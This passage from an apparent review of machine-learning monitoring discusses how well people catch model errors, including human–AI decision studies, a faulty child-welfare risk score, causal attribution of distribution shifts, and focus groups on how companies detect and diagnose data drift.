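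A simple calculation shows what a person has to do to improve on the model. Let w be the share of the model's predictions that are wrong. Let c be the chance that the person overrules a wrong prediction and f the chance that the person overrules a correct one. When there are only two possible answers, overruling a wrong prediction always corrects it, so the person improves on the model only if

w × c > (1 − w) × f

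The person must therefore be at least (1 − w)/w times as likely to overrule a wrong prediction as a correct one. The table gives this ratio for each task, calculated from the model accuracy that Liu and colleagues report.

| Task and cases | People alone | Model alone | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial, familiar | 60.9% | 68.4% | 2.2 |
| Release before trial, shifted | 55.9% | 55.0% | 1.2 |
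| Reoffending, familiar | 60.0% | 65.5% | 1.9 |
| Reoffending, shifted | 54.5% | 56.1% | 1.3 |
| Profession, familiar | 63.5% | 84.1% | more than 5.3 |
| Profession, shifted | 68.4% | 76.6% | more than 3.3 |

(The factors for professions are minimums, because someone who rejects a wrong profession may choose another wrong one.)

On familiar cases, people with the model's help did worse than the model alone in every task. On shifted cases they came closer, but they did not do significantly better than the model in any version of the experiment. The gap would have narrowed even if people had judged as before, because a less accurate model is easier to match. The shift affected people too, and both they and the models did worse on younger defendants.

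There is some evidence that people became more discerning. In the release task, participants agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when defendants were young. But they also tended to agree less often with its correct predictions about them, so part of the change was a general tendency to disagree. With familiar defendants, participants were no better than chance at choosing which predictions to overrule. In the biography task, where they were more confident, the shift made little difference to how often they accepted a wrong answer.

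Participants saw the two kinds of case together, so the results concern single cases and don't show whether people notice a model becoming less reliable over time. Online workers also know much less about defendants than a judge does, and both they and the model had only about seven facts about each defendant.

### Do explanations help people notice faults?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments that tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom.

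Participants estimated the prices of ten ordinary apartments, then two odd ones. One odd apartment, an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was priced far too high by the model. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. The second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result. For the other odd apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants who had no model made the best estimates. The model helped participants on ordinary apartments, though they would have done even better by accepting its predictions unchanged.

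Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the strange layout because the formula gave them so much to read. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Software can often produce such a message, since an outlier detector doesn't need the true price to flag a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

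In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they learned about the model. Those who later saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. Making a judgment first may have led them to look at the apartment more carefully. This comparison is weaker than the others because the experiments also differed in other ways.

Medical training does not remove the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant judged two cases without a model, three with an ordinary model, and three with a deliberately biased model.

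The University of Michigan, where the researchers work, describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heatmaps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that influenced the model's predictions. For patients over 80, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have revealed the bias. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another model that associated being overweight with heart failure, and its heatmaps highlighted body fat.

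| What clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with no model (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without a model. Biased models lowered their accuracy, and the explanations recovered only about two percentage points of that loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants had not known that patients' characteristics could systematically bias a model. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, far too few to establish a pattern, but could have rejected each one based on the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and X-ray.

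A localized fault can also stay hidden in an average. Based on these figures, if an ordinary model became this badly biased for 2% of patients, clinicians' average accuracy would still be about 2.6 points higher than without any model. The hospital would see an overall benefit even though diagnoses in the affected group had become much worse. Average accuracy would be lower with the model than without it only if the fault affected more than about a fifth of patients.

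Explanations that people can manipulate did no better than fixed ones. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, some participants could change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. In the court tasks, these participants were more likely than those with fixed explanations to call the model's help useful, but they were no more accurate and no better at rejecting wrong predictions. A team that asked them whether the explanations helped would therefore have been misled. These participants were also more likely to say that they had relied on age in one task and on race in the other.

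Explanations may add little even when nothing is wrong with the model. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing a model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps as explanations brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

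A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study the same problem in real decisions. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated by a model from public records about the family. If the model predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

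Some of the scores were wrong because a fault in the database queries passed certain facts about a family to the model as zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores shown on screen. Most were equal or close. The researchers then looked at what workers had done when the two scores differed.

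Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. The extra investigations were usually worthwhile, as social workers later offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. When the true score called for a mandatory investigation, workers were about equally likely to investigate no matter how low the displayed score was.

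Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They overruled the mistaken ones somewhat more often, even though this required a supervisor's approval. Outside the highest range, scores that were too high made little difference to their decisions.

The workers had two sources of information that the model lacked. They had spoken to the caller, and they could read the family's history in the county's records, which were still correct because the fault had damaged only the copy of the data that went into the model. A second program with access to the original records could have found the zeros by comparing the two copies, but it would have needed some other way to learn what the caller had said.

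It is less clear that workers recognized when scores were wrong, because someone who listened to the caller, read the file and largely ignored the score would have made similar decisions. Workers did not ignore the tool completely, since the share of families with a true mandatory score who were investigated rose from 58% before its introduction to 71% afterwards. But the study can't show whether workers thought a wrong score was a mistake or simply had a stronger reason to act.

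De-Arteaga and colleagues write that workers might have detected the fault behind the mistakes if the tool had displayed the facts it used, which implies that they did not. Workers made hundreds of sensible decisions about individual families, but nobody had the job of putting those decisions together, so they did not lead to a warning about the system.

A program could do that job by counting how often workers overrule the score. They declined 34% of all the investigations marked as mandatory and 43% of those marked as mandatory by mistake. If a new fault raised the rate from 34% to 43%, a comparison of about 180 affected cases would usually reveal it. The count would not identify the cause, and a change in staff or in the county's budget could also change the rate. But it would use what workers know about each family as evidence about the model, without anyone having to remember hundreds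 of calls.

### When people improve on the model

To improve on a model, people have to overrule it mostly when it is wrong, so they need information related to its errors. A person who sees only the model's inputs and interprets them as the model does will tend to make the same mistakes. The call workers had better information than the model. But the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues also had plenty of information and still followed the biased predictions, so people must also use their information before they accept the model's answer.

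De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest reasons why the call workers did so. The workers had learned the job before the tool existed, so they were used to reading the records. The tool also did not explain its score, and an explanation might have satisfied them and kept them from looking further. The researchers could not test either idea. The first is worrying because staff who start work after a model arrives may never acquire the habit of reading the records. A hospital could encourage this habit by asking clinicians for their own diagnosis before it displays the model's. The third apartment experiment gives this approach some support.

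Checking also takes time. Reviewing earlier research, De-Arteaga and colleagues report that people rely too much on automated advice when they are under time pressure or the task is complex, and rely on it less when they are accountable for their decisions. A clinician with two minutes per patient may have access to the same records as a call worker but too little time to read them.

Feedback matters most for noticing a change over many cases. Without outcomes, nobody can be sure whether the model has become worse or the user's judgment is wrong. Massey and Wu's participants adjusted little to base rates they could see, so even with outcomes, people do better with a written record of past error rates than with their impressions. People can also lose confidence in a model too quickly. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which participants stopped using an algorithm after seeing it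 make mistakes, even when it was still more accurate than they were.

Software can warn people when to doubt a prediction. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park and colleagues (2021) converted a measure of how unusual each case was into a confidence score. In their user study, the score helped participants trust only high-confidence predictions and disregard the rest. As with the message about odd apartments, the program flagged unfamiliar cases and people decided what to do about them.

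Such warnings work only if enough of them are right. Suppose a model now fails on a subgroup that makes up 2% of cases, and a detector flags 80% of that subgroup and 5% of other cases. Only a quarter of its warnings will concern the subgroup. If it flags 1% of other cases instead, the share rises to 62%. Staff have reason to ignore the first detector, especially as many teams already receive more alerts than they can examine.

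## Can the cause of a shift be read from the data?

Once a team knows that an alarm is genuine, it has to find out what caused the shift. The data that set off the alarm often can't show the cause, because different causes can produce exactly the same records. Telling them apart then requires information from outside those records. Olson and colleagues wrote that this often takes a person, but a log entry or a calendar is sometimes enough.

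### The same records from different causes

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* uses the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will fail to renew, partly from how much they listen. One week, recorded listening falls. Users may really be listening less, in which case more of them are about to leave. Or a table join may have failed because user identifiers didn't match, so the data pipeline found no listening events for some users and recorded zeros. Those users still listen as much as before and are no more likely to leave.

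The paper therefore separates two processes. One generates the true inputs X and the outcomes Y. The other records the inputs, turning X into the stored values X*. A model receives only X*, whose distribution depends on both processes:

P(X*) = sum over x of P(X* | X = x) × P(X = x)

A pipeline fault alters the first factor and a change in behaviour alters the second, but a detector that compares old and new values of X* measures only the result.

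Suppose the service records only whether each user listened in the past month. In the reference data, 20% of users were inactive, and 30% of them left, compared with 5% of active users. Now the share recorded as inactive rises to 50%. The table lists three possible explanations.

| | Reference data | Users listen less | Join fails for 37.5% of users | Users listen less, but inactive users become more loyal |
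|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as inactive | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Really inactive | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of recorded inactive users who leave | 30% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Share of recorded active users who leave | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of all users who leave | 10% | 17.5% | 10% | 10% |

Before anyone knows who has left, the three explanations fit the records equally well, and combinations of them also fit. For example, if users have become more active but the join has failed for half of them, the true share who leave could be as low as 5%. Data from more users would not narrow the range of possible values, although a larger sample would fix many of the detection failures described earlier.

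Once the service has labels showing who left, it can rule out the first explanation, but every recorded number would still be the same under the other two, a failed join and concept drift. The service therefore can't tell from the records alone whether to repair the join or retrain the model.

The pipeline could solve the problem by storing one extra column that flags whether the join succeeded for each user. The service would then see that the join had failed for 37.5% of users. If the failures were random, it would also find that 20% of the remaining users were inactive, as before.

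Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, proved a more general result about data that differ only in how often values are missing. If the data include indicators of which values are missing, the problem reduces to covariate shift, which has many standard corrections. If values go unreported at random without indicators, the relation between recorded inputs and outcomes changes. The best linear model for the old data can then do arbitrarily worse on the new data than always predicting the average.

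They also proved that a team can sometimes work out the best model for the new data even if nobody can determine how many values are missing. The team may therefore be able to repair its model without a full diagnosis. But the proof relies on the assumption that only the recording has changed, and the streaming service doesn't know whether that is true.

### Two estimates that assume opposite causes

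Teams without current labels often estimate how well a model is doing. Two common methods each assume one of the causes in the streaming example.

Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. It weights each labelled reference record by its density ratio, so that the weighted records have the same mix of inputs as the current ones. In the invented example, inactive users get a weight of 50/20, or 2.5, and active users 50/80, or 0.625. The weighted data imply that 17.5% of users will leave. That estimate is right if users are listening less and their chance of leaving, given their activity, is unchanged, but it is far too high if the join has failed.

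Optimal transport, as used here, assumes that the way the data is recorded has changed. It pairs current records with reference records so that the input values move as little as possible in total, then assigns the current records the outcomes of the reference records they were paired with. In the example, it would predict that 10% of users will leave, which is correct if a join failed but not if listening really declined.

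The researchers tested both methods on real subscription data from a streaming service. They simulated a change in behaviour by including more users with low activity, and a failed join by writing zeros for a random half of the records. Both methods then estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The table shows the average error over 30 trials and, for comparison, the error from assuming that F1 had not changed.

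| Simulated shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption held. When the assumption failed, the method did worse than assuming no shift, and both methods did worse when both shifts were present. A team that doesn't know the cause of a shift has no good way to choose between the methods.

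This small demonstration used one data set and one kind of model, and the exact errors would differ elsewhere. But the direction of the errors follows from the methods' assumptions, so it should hold more generally.

### What a correct diagnosis is worth

The same paper proposes a way to estimate performance when both processes have changed, provided engineers know which faults occurred. A program first reproduces the fault on the labelled reference data. For example, if 30% of joins failed this week, it blanks the joined columns for 30% of the reference records and fills them in as the pipeline would. It then reweights the records to match the current population, using only information the fault has not affected. Finally, it runs the model on these records and compares the predictions with the known outcomes. To estimate the benefit of a repair, it repeats the test without the fault and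 takes the difference.

The researchers tried this on twelve benchmark data sets and three collections of dated records on streaming subscriptions, trip durations and loan defaults. The data already contained differences between populations, and the researchers added six kinds of fault, including missing fields, failed joins, out-of-date tables and changed category codes.

The combined method had the lowest average error in 27 of 30 comparisons. For the streaming data with missing values, its error in F1 was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting, 0.102 for reproducing only the fault, 0.112 for assuming no change and 0.157 for optimal transport. For loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming that F1 had not changed gave a slightly smaller error (0.029) than the combined method (0.034).

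Reweighting to the current population also improved estimates of a repair's benefit in all 30 comparisons. A simulated twelve-week deployment included five deliberate faults in the streaming data, and outcomes arrived after 37 days. In week 6, the join to the table of user profiles failed for many users, but repairing it would hardly have improved the model. A changed payment code mattered more. In week 9, the most valuable repair was to correct the units of some monetary amounts. The combined method identified this repair, which appeared slightly harmful when tested on the old population.

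In week 8, the model's performance dropped sharply and the method missed it. The share of users leaving had nearly doubled from the week before. This increase was already in the original data, and the researchers could not establish its cause. Reproducing known faults and changes in the recorded mix of users did not help, because neither explained the increase.

In the main experiments, the researchers always told the program which fault they had introduced. In a further test with four faults at once, its estimates improved as the researchers told it about more of the faults. They did not test what happens if someone identifies the wrong fault. The results are good evidence that a correct diagnosis is useful, but they don't show how a team would reach one.

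### Clues in richer data

Real data contain more clues than the one fact per user that the invented streaming service recorded. A failed join would usually affect every column from the joined table at once, while a loss of interest would probably leave many users with low activity instead of none. The speed of the change is another clue, as the data scientists told Palmeiro and colleagues.

Such clues can make one cause much more likely than another, but using them requires knowing what each cause usually looks like. They can also mislead. If the streaming app stopped working for a day, every user's listening would suddenly fall to zero, which might look like a data error even though the zeros would be correct.

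Images contain far more information than a few columns of activity data. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) used this information to distinguish three types of shift without new labels: label shift (which they call prevalence shift), covariate shift (caused by a new scanner, for example), and a mixture of the two.

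The right remedy depends on the cause of the shift. Recalibrating the model's outputs can often correct for a change in prevalence. If the images have changed instead, the same correction can make the model much worse, and engineers may have to adjust the images or retrain the model.

Their program works in steps:

1. It compares the diagnostic model's outputs on old and new images. It also uses maximum mean discrepancy to compare general features of the images, which come from a second network trained without diagnostic labels.
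2. If either comparison finds a shift, it estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs and resamples the old images to match.
3. It compares the general features again. If the difference has gone, it reports a prevalence shift.
4. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed. The program then checks the model's outputs. If these differed before the adjustment and no longer do, it reports a mixed shift, and otherwise a covariate shift.

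The two comparisons in the first step are sensitive to different kinds of shift. When the share of women among chest X-ray patients changed, comparing the model's outputs detected the change less than 5% of the time, because sex had little to do with the model's predictions. Comparing the general features detected it in 85% of trials with 250 images. Changes in prevalence were easier to detect from the outputs.

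Roschewitz and colleagues tested the program on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. With 1,000 new images, it correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. With 500 new images, or 250 examinations for mammograms, it identified 89% of covariate shifts that came from different scanners or sites.

So software can sometimes reliably identify the type of a shift from the data. It succeeds partly because it chooses from a short list of types. The researchers created each shift by resampling existing images, so the correct type was always on the list. The list did not include concept drift, which the program could not have identified without labels.

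The type of a shift also only partly identifies its cause. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients. They suggest adding recorded information about each image to tell the two apart.

### Attributing a shift to causal mechanisms

Another approach starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, use such a graph to break a system into separate mechanisms. If PA_j stands for the direct causes of variable X_j, then

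P(X₁, …, X_n) = P(X₁ | PA₁) × … × P(X_n | PA_n)

Each factor describes how one variable depends on its causes, and each can change without the others. If younger people listen more and their share of users grows, listening will rise even though the relation between age and listening hasn't changed, and the method attributes the rise to age. If listening instead rises within every age group, the method attributes the rise to the mechanism for listening.

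When several mechanisms change, the effect of one can depend on which others have already changed. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Suppose that a model's error rises from 10% to 20% after changes in patients' ages and in how their vital signs depend on age. The error would be 13% if only the ages had changed, and 15% if only the relationship between age and vital signs had changed. The change in ages adds 3 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 4 points, and the share of the other change is 6.

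Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply this idea to a model's performance. Nobody has data from a hospital where only the ages changed, so they estimate the model's error for each combination of changed and unchanged factors by reweighting the reference data.

They tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the US Midwest, after removing some older patients to create a known shift, and applied it to hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. The researchers then trained a new model on data with more older patients, which reduced the performance loss by 36.6%. This also worked better than retraining on both regions together, since only 250 Southern patients were available. The attribution led to a useful repair, but the researchers had partly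 created the shift themselves.

These calculations need the right causal graph, and data alone can't always provide it. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two variables and a model that predicts Y as φ times X. In one case, Y causes X and the average of Y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, X causes Y and the average of X moves by the same amount. The model's mean squared error rises by

(1 − φ)² × (μ₂² − μ₁²)

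in both cases, but the first rise comes from the mechanism for Y and the second from the mechanism for X.

With labelled data from both periods, an analyst could tell these two cases apart by checking whether P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) had stayed the same. But this requires assuming that only one mechanism has changed. If both may have changed, either causal direction can fit the data. Zhang and colleagues found that when they gave their method a graph with the arrow reversed, it attributed part of the shift to each variable.

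Algorithms can learn part of a causal graph from data. Budhathoki and colleagues studied why men and women had different incomes in US census records from 1994. An algorithm found which of three variables (education, occupation and income) were linked, and the researchers used their own knowledge to decide the direction of each link. The method attributed almost all of the income difference to men and women with the same level of education having different jobs.

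That result locates the difference but doesn't explain it. The researchers suggest that men and women study different subjects and that women more often care for relatives. Neither factor was in the graph. It recorded people's level of education but not their subject, so a difference in subject would appear as a difference in occupation. Any unmeasured cause can make a difference appear to come from the wrong variable in this way, and the method of Zhang and colleagues assumes that there are no such causes.

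A team can draw a graph once and reuse it at every alarm, like the scenarios in Expert Monitoring. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* extends this idea to the pipeline. Its maps include the model's version, the age of each table, the rate of parsing errors and facts about the customers. Software would first find the part of the system where a shift began, then search that part for a fault, and finally check whether outside conditions could explain any of the shift that the fault did not.

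One possible result is "cannot determine". If the company has released a new product feature and nobody has added it to the map, software can trace a shift to user activity but no further. No experiments have yet tested the maps. They would also require the company to trace individual records from their source to the final decision, which current tools can't generally do.

### Asking someone who knows

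A program can ask a person instead of storing everything in advance. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop handling of knowledge drift*, consider a digital assistant that learns where its user is and whom she is with. It keeps a hierarchy of concepts in which, for example, Dave belongs under "boss" and Bob under "friend".

The user, Ann, visits another branch of her company, and Mary, the branch manager, takes her out for lunch and dinner. Mary now looks like a friend in the software assistant's data. If the assistant classifies her as one, it will make mistakes after Ann returns home and will need many examples to correct them. When Ann is promoted and Dave starts to report to her, the assistant should move him to "subordinate", but the data may look like an ordinary change in how often they meet. Ann knows at once what caused each change.

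The researchers' program, TRCKD, has three stages:

1. **Detection.** For each concept, it compares a set of recent examples with a set of older ones using maximum mean discrepancy. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it reports drift.
2. **Disambiguation.** It guesses what kind of change has occurred and shows the guess to the user, who confirms or corrects it. It can also show examples that illustrate the change.
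3. **Adaptation.** It updates the model according to the answer. If a concept's examples have changed, it discards all but the latest. If a concept no longer exists, such as a holiday home that Ann has sold, it deletes the concept. If Dave has become a subordinate, it removes his examples from "boss" and adds them to "subordinate".

The program could not choose the right update in the third stage without the second. In the experiments, TRCKD needed answers to about 1.5 questions per run on average. In runs with four successive changes, its F1 score was up to 10% higher than its competitors' on a set of artificial objects and up to 5% higher on handwritten characters.

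However, the user in these experiments was a program that always gave the correct answer, not a person. The experiments also supplied the true label of every new example, which a real assistant would often have to request. The answers could help only when the detector prompted a question in time. When single changes affected the handwritten characters, it often failed to do so, and TRCKD did no better than versions that never asked.

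A detector could also question users too often. When Bontempelli and colleagues tried another statistical test, it reported about 15 changes per run in an experiment that contained four. They expected real users to lose interest quickly if questioned that often. The simulated user in their experiment never got tired, forgot an event or misunderstood a question.

The study also compared TRCKD with automatic ways of identifying the change. One checked whether two concepts now always occurred together, and another tried to reconstruct the hierarchy from recent examples. Both generally did worse, and the second often detected changes that had not happened. These methods used only the examples that the assistant had received, and had no access to sources such as a company directory, which would show that Dave now reports to Ann. The comparison therefore shows how valuable the correct answer is,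 but doesn't test whether it has to come from Ann.

### Which facts are missing from the records?

The identification argument has the same gap. It proves that some information must come from outside the model's data, but any accurate source would do, such as a flag on each join, a staff directory or a well-informed colleague.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* describes a shop whose records show fewer page visits by younger customers. The right response depends on the cause. If the shop ran a campaign aimed at older people, it can wait. If a competitor's sale changed younger customers' behaviour, the model needs retraining. If the structure of a table changed without warning while other data went out of date, engineers need to repair the pipeline. Most of the evidence that would separate these causes could already be in the shop's own systems, as error logs, update times and a list of campaigns.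 Evidence of the competitor's sale would come from outside, but a program could look for news of it.

Companies often don't keep this evidence or don't connect it to their alarms. The table summarizes what *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* reports from seven focus groups with 37 practitioners.

| Fact needed | Where a team could record it | What the focus groups reported |
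|---|---|---|
| A table was out of date | Time of its last update | One group recorded this |
| A processing step lost or altered data | Diagram of how data flow through the pipeline | Two groups had one |
| Someone changed a setting | Version history | Versions existed, but software did not link them to alarms |
| An outside event changed behaviour | Calendar or news feed | Teams had no system for this and asked analysts |
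| An output is wrong for a certain kind of case | Written rule | Two groups had simple rules, such as limits on age; most relied at least partly on people's judgment |

The first three facts concern the company's own software, so the company could record them automatically. A person may have to find them now, mainly because nobody has connected the systems. The differing counts of emergency visits in SHIFT's readmission study are a similar case.

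Outside events are harder, because nobody can list them all in advance. Rules about correct outputs are harder still, because experts may be unable to define a bad result in advance, even if they can recognize one. The focus groups also found that data scientists and business staff sometimes disagreed about what "correct" meant, which more records would not settle. For example, a data scientist might accept a prediction that matched the true frequency of an outcome, while a manager wanted the system to take a certain number of actions.

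A record of an event also doesn't prove that the event caused the shift. If a campaign and a software update happen in the same week, a calendar will contain both, and an employee who remembers the campaign may blame it too quickly. Engineers can test for a pipeline fault more directly by running the old version of the code on this week's raw data and checking whether the shift disappears. Software can also run this test, if someone has kept the old code and the raw data.

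The shop can't run such a test on a competitor's campaign, because it can't rerun the week without the campaign. It can compare customers in regions the campaign reached with customers elsewhere, but first it has to learn where the campaign ran. If the competitor sent its offers privately, the first employee to find out may be the one who takes a customer's call to cancel.

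## Who notices and explains shifts in working systems?

In organizations that have described their monitoring, software usually detects that a number has changed, and people work out what the change means. People also notice some problems before any detector does, mostly when a model's output interrupts or annoys them. The evidence comes from interviews, literature reviews and organizations' accounts of their own failures, so it describes how teams work with their current tools.

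### The focus groups

The most detailed account is *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, the source of the earlier table of facts missing from companies' records. Leest and three colleagues held seven group discussions at six organizations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Each lasted 54 to 82 minutes and had four to nine participants. The researchers showed participants a poster of a model's surroundings, from outside events through the data pipeline to the decisions made with the predictions. Participants then described real incidents, including how each one was noticed and how they found the cause. The researchers kept their questions neutral and did not say what kinds of information they were looking for.

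Of the 37 participants, 17 were data scientists, 15 were machine-learning engineers, three were platform engineers and two were business staff. Nobody took part as an analyst or domain expert, so the study's account of analysts comes from the people who consult them. Four of the seven sessions were with teams the researchers rated as early-stage, with mostly manual monitoring, and only one was with a team they rated as advanced. The researchers did not examine dashboards or incident records, so they relied on what participants remembered and chose to tell them.

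### Changes are easy to detect and hard to interpret

Six of the seven groups tracked the distribution of their model's predictions and treated it as a general sign of trouble. Six groups also described data integrity problems, such as tables that had stopped updating or arrived empty, which were the most common kind of failure in the study. If that is typical, most diagnoses require logs more than knowledge of the outside world. But companies call engineers and data scientists when a table breaks, so a study of business analysts might have produced a different list.

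Participants rarely had trouble detecting a change, but most groups struggled to tell technical faults from harmless variation. One participant said the difficulty with metrics is that "they naturally go up or down".

Statistical tests can make this worse in a large company. With a million records in each window, a change of only 0.004 standard deviations in a feature's average gives an expected z-score of 2.8, enough to set off an alarm at the usual 5% level. If customers' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, their average age has to change by only about three weeks to produce that score. Very large samples therefore produce alarms about shifts that make no practical difference. Olson and colleagues' first reason for involving people, that someone has to know whether a change is large enough to matter, applies most clearly here.

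*From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies by the same research group, calls the result alert fatigue and attributes it to thresholds that people set without knowledge of the field. Engineers often write their own rules instead, such as one that raises an alarm when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) adds that poorly explained alerts contribute to the fatigue.

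The team with the most advanced monitoring had found a partial remedy. It treated a shift as important only when several signals moved together, for example when a feature had more missing values and the predictions also changed. If two signals each give a false alarm on 5% of days, independently of each other, each produces about 18 false alarms a year, but both do so on the same day only about once a year. However, the team would also miss more real faults. If each signal catches 80% of them, again independently, requiring both signals catches only 64%.

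Under such a rule, the team would be most likely to dismiss localized shifts. A fault that affects 2% of customers may clearly raise the number of missing values in one column but barely change the overall distribution of predictions, so the team would dismiss it. The team could avoid this by applying the rule within subgroups, but that would require more tests and produce more false alarms.

### Subgroups, analysts and angry phone calls

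Four of the groups already tracked their metrics by subgroup, such as country, product category, or new and established customers. This revealed shifts that an average would hide and sometimes gave them a clue to the cause. In one incident, predictions changed in every subgroup, with more false positives in some and more false negatives in others. The team took this as an early sign of an internal fault, since an outside event such as a national holiday would probably have affected only some customers. The cause turned out to be an outage in a system that supplied the model.

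This rule of thumb is sensible but can fail in both directions, because a pandemic affects customers everywhere and a fault in one country's data feed affects only that country. The rule also works only with subgroups someone has already defined. Participants did not describe using software that searches for unknown subgroups, such as SHIFT.

When teams could not explain a shift from the data, they asked analysts what had happened in the world. At one bank, analysts watched the data live and had an agreed way to report new trends to the modelling team, so they could speak up without being asked. Elsewhere, every alert required a separate conversation.

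Five groups relied at least partly on people outside the team to recognize wrong outputs. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," said one participant, and others learned of problems through "an angry phone call". This arrangement takes the modelling team almost no effort to set up, but it works only if the error reaches someone who recognizes it, knows whom to call, and bothers to call.

Four groups measured outcomes, which should make a team less dependent on complaints. But acting on a model's prediction can prevent the team from learning the outcome. For example, a bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never learn whether it was genuine. Two groups therefore set aside a small part of their traffic, where the model made predictions but nobody acted on them. Two others said that regulation or business risk prevented them from doing the same.

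### The cost of tracing a fault

The advanced team also described a problem that began when someone changed a setting in the software that brought in source data. The effect passed through several stages of the pipeline before appearing as a rise in false positives. A participant described "a pretty busy two weeks figuring out what happened". The team had no diagram of how its data flowed, and different teams controlled the rules before, after and between its models.

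Another team did have such a diagram, which its pipeline software had drawn automatically. When the number of records fell, team members followed the diagram, checked each filter and quickly found the one responsible. The faults were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that better documentation would have saved much of the two weeks. Someone still had to read the diagram, though a program could perform the same steps.

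A diagram helps only after someone suspects a problem. A third team that also had a diagram discovered after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data. The study does not establish whether the filter was there from the start. If it was, a detector that compares new data with old would have found no change, because the filter affected both. Noticing the loss would then have required a person who knew roughly how many records to expect, or a rule that checked the count against such an estimate.

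None of the participants used causal graphs or stored scenarios of outside events in production. Leest and colleagues had proposed both ideas in earlier work, so they have an interest in showing that companies lack this kind of context, but they report the lack of adoption fairly frankly. Because no participant used these tools, current practice doesn't show whether they would work.

### What the reviews count as automated

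In their literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) examined 136 studies and concluded that automated, customizable monitoring was scarce. In November 2026, much the same group published the literature review of systems in production cited in the first section. They sorted monitoring into six stages and recorded how far each was automated.

| Stage | Mostly done by software | Shared, or mostly done by people |
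|---|---|---|
| Define what to monitor | | People choose metrics and write rules for valid data; software often helps to set baselines and thresholds |
| Observe | Intercepting requests and responses | Adding the code that collects other signals |
| Detect | Statistical tests, distance measures, rule checks | |
| Notify | Sending alerts | Writing reports; looking at dashboards |
| Analyze | | Reading logs, investigating subgroups, reviewing outputs |
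| Respond | Blocking forbidden outputs | Retraining, which is fully automated in some systems and partly in others |

The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. The 2025 review defines fully automated monitoring as detecting issues and raising alerts without human help, so a system could count as fully automated even if people did all the diagnosis. The later review also drew on different material. Of its 94 sources, 39 were websites for monitoring tools, which describe what a product can do. Vendors have little reason to describe what customers must do by hand.

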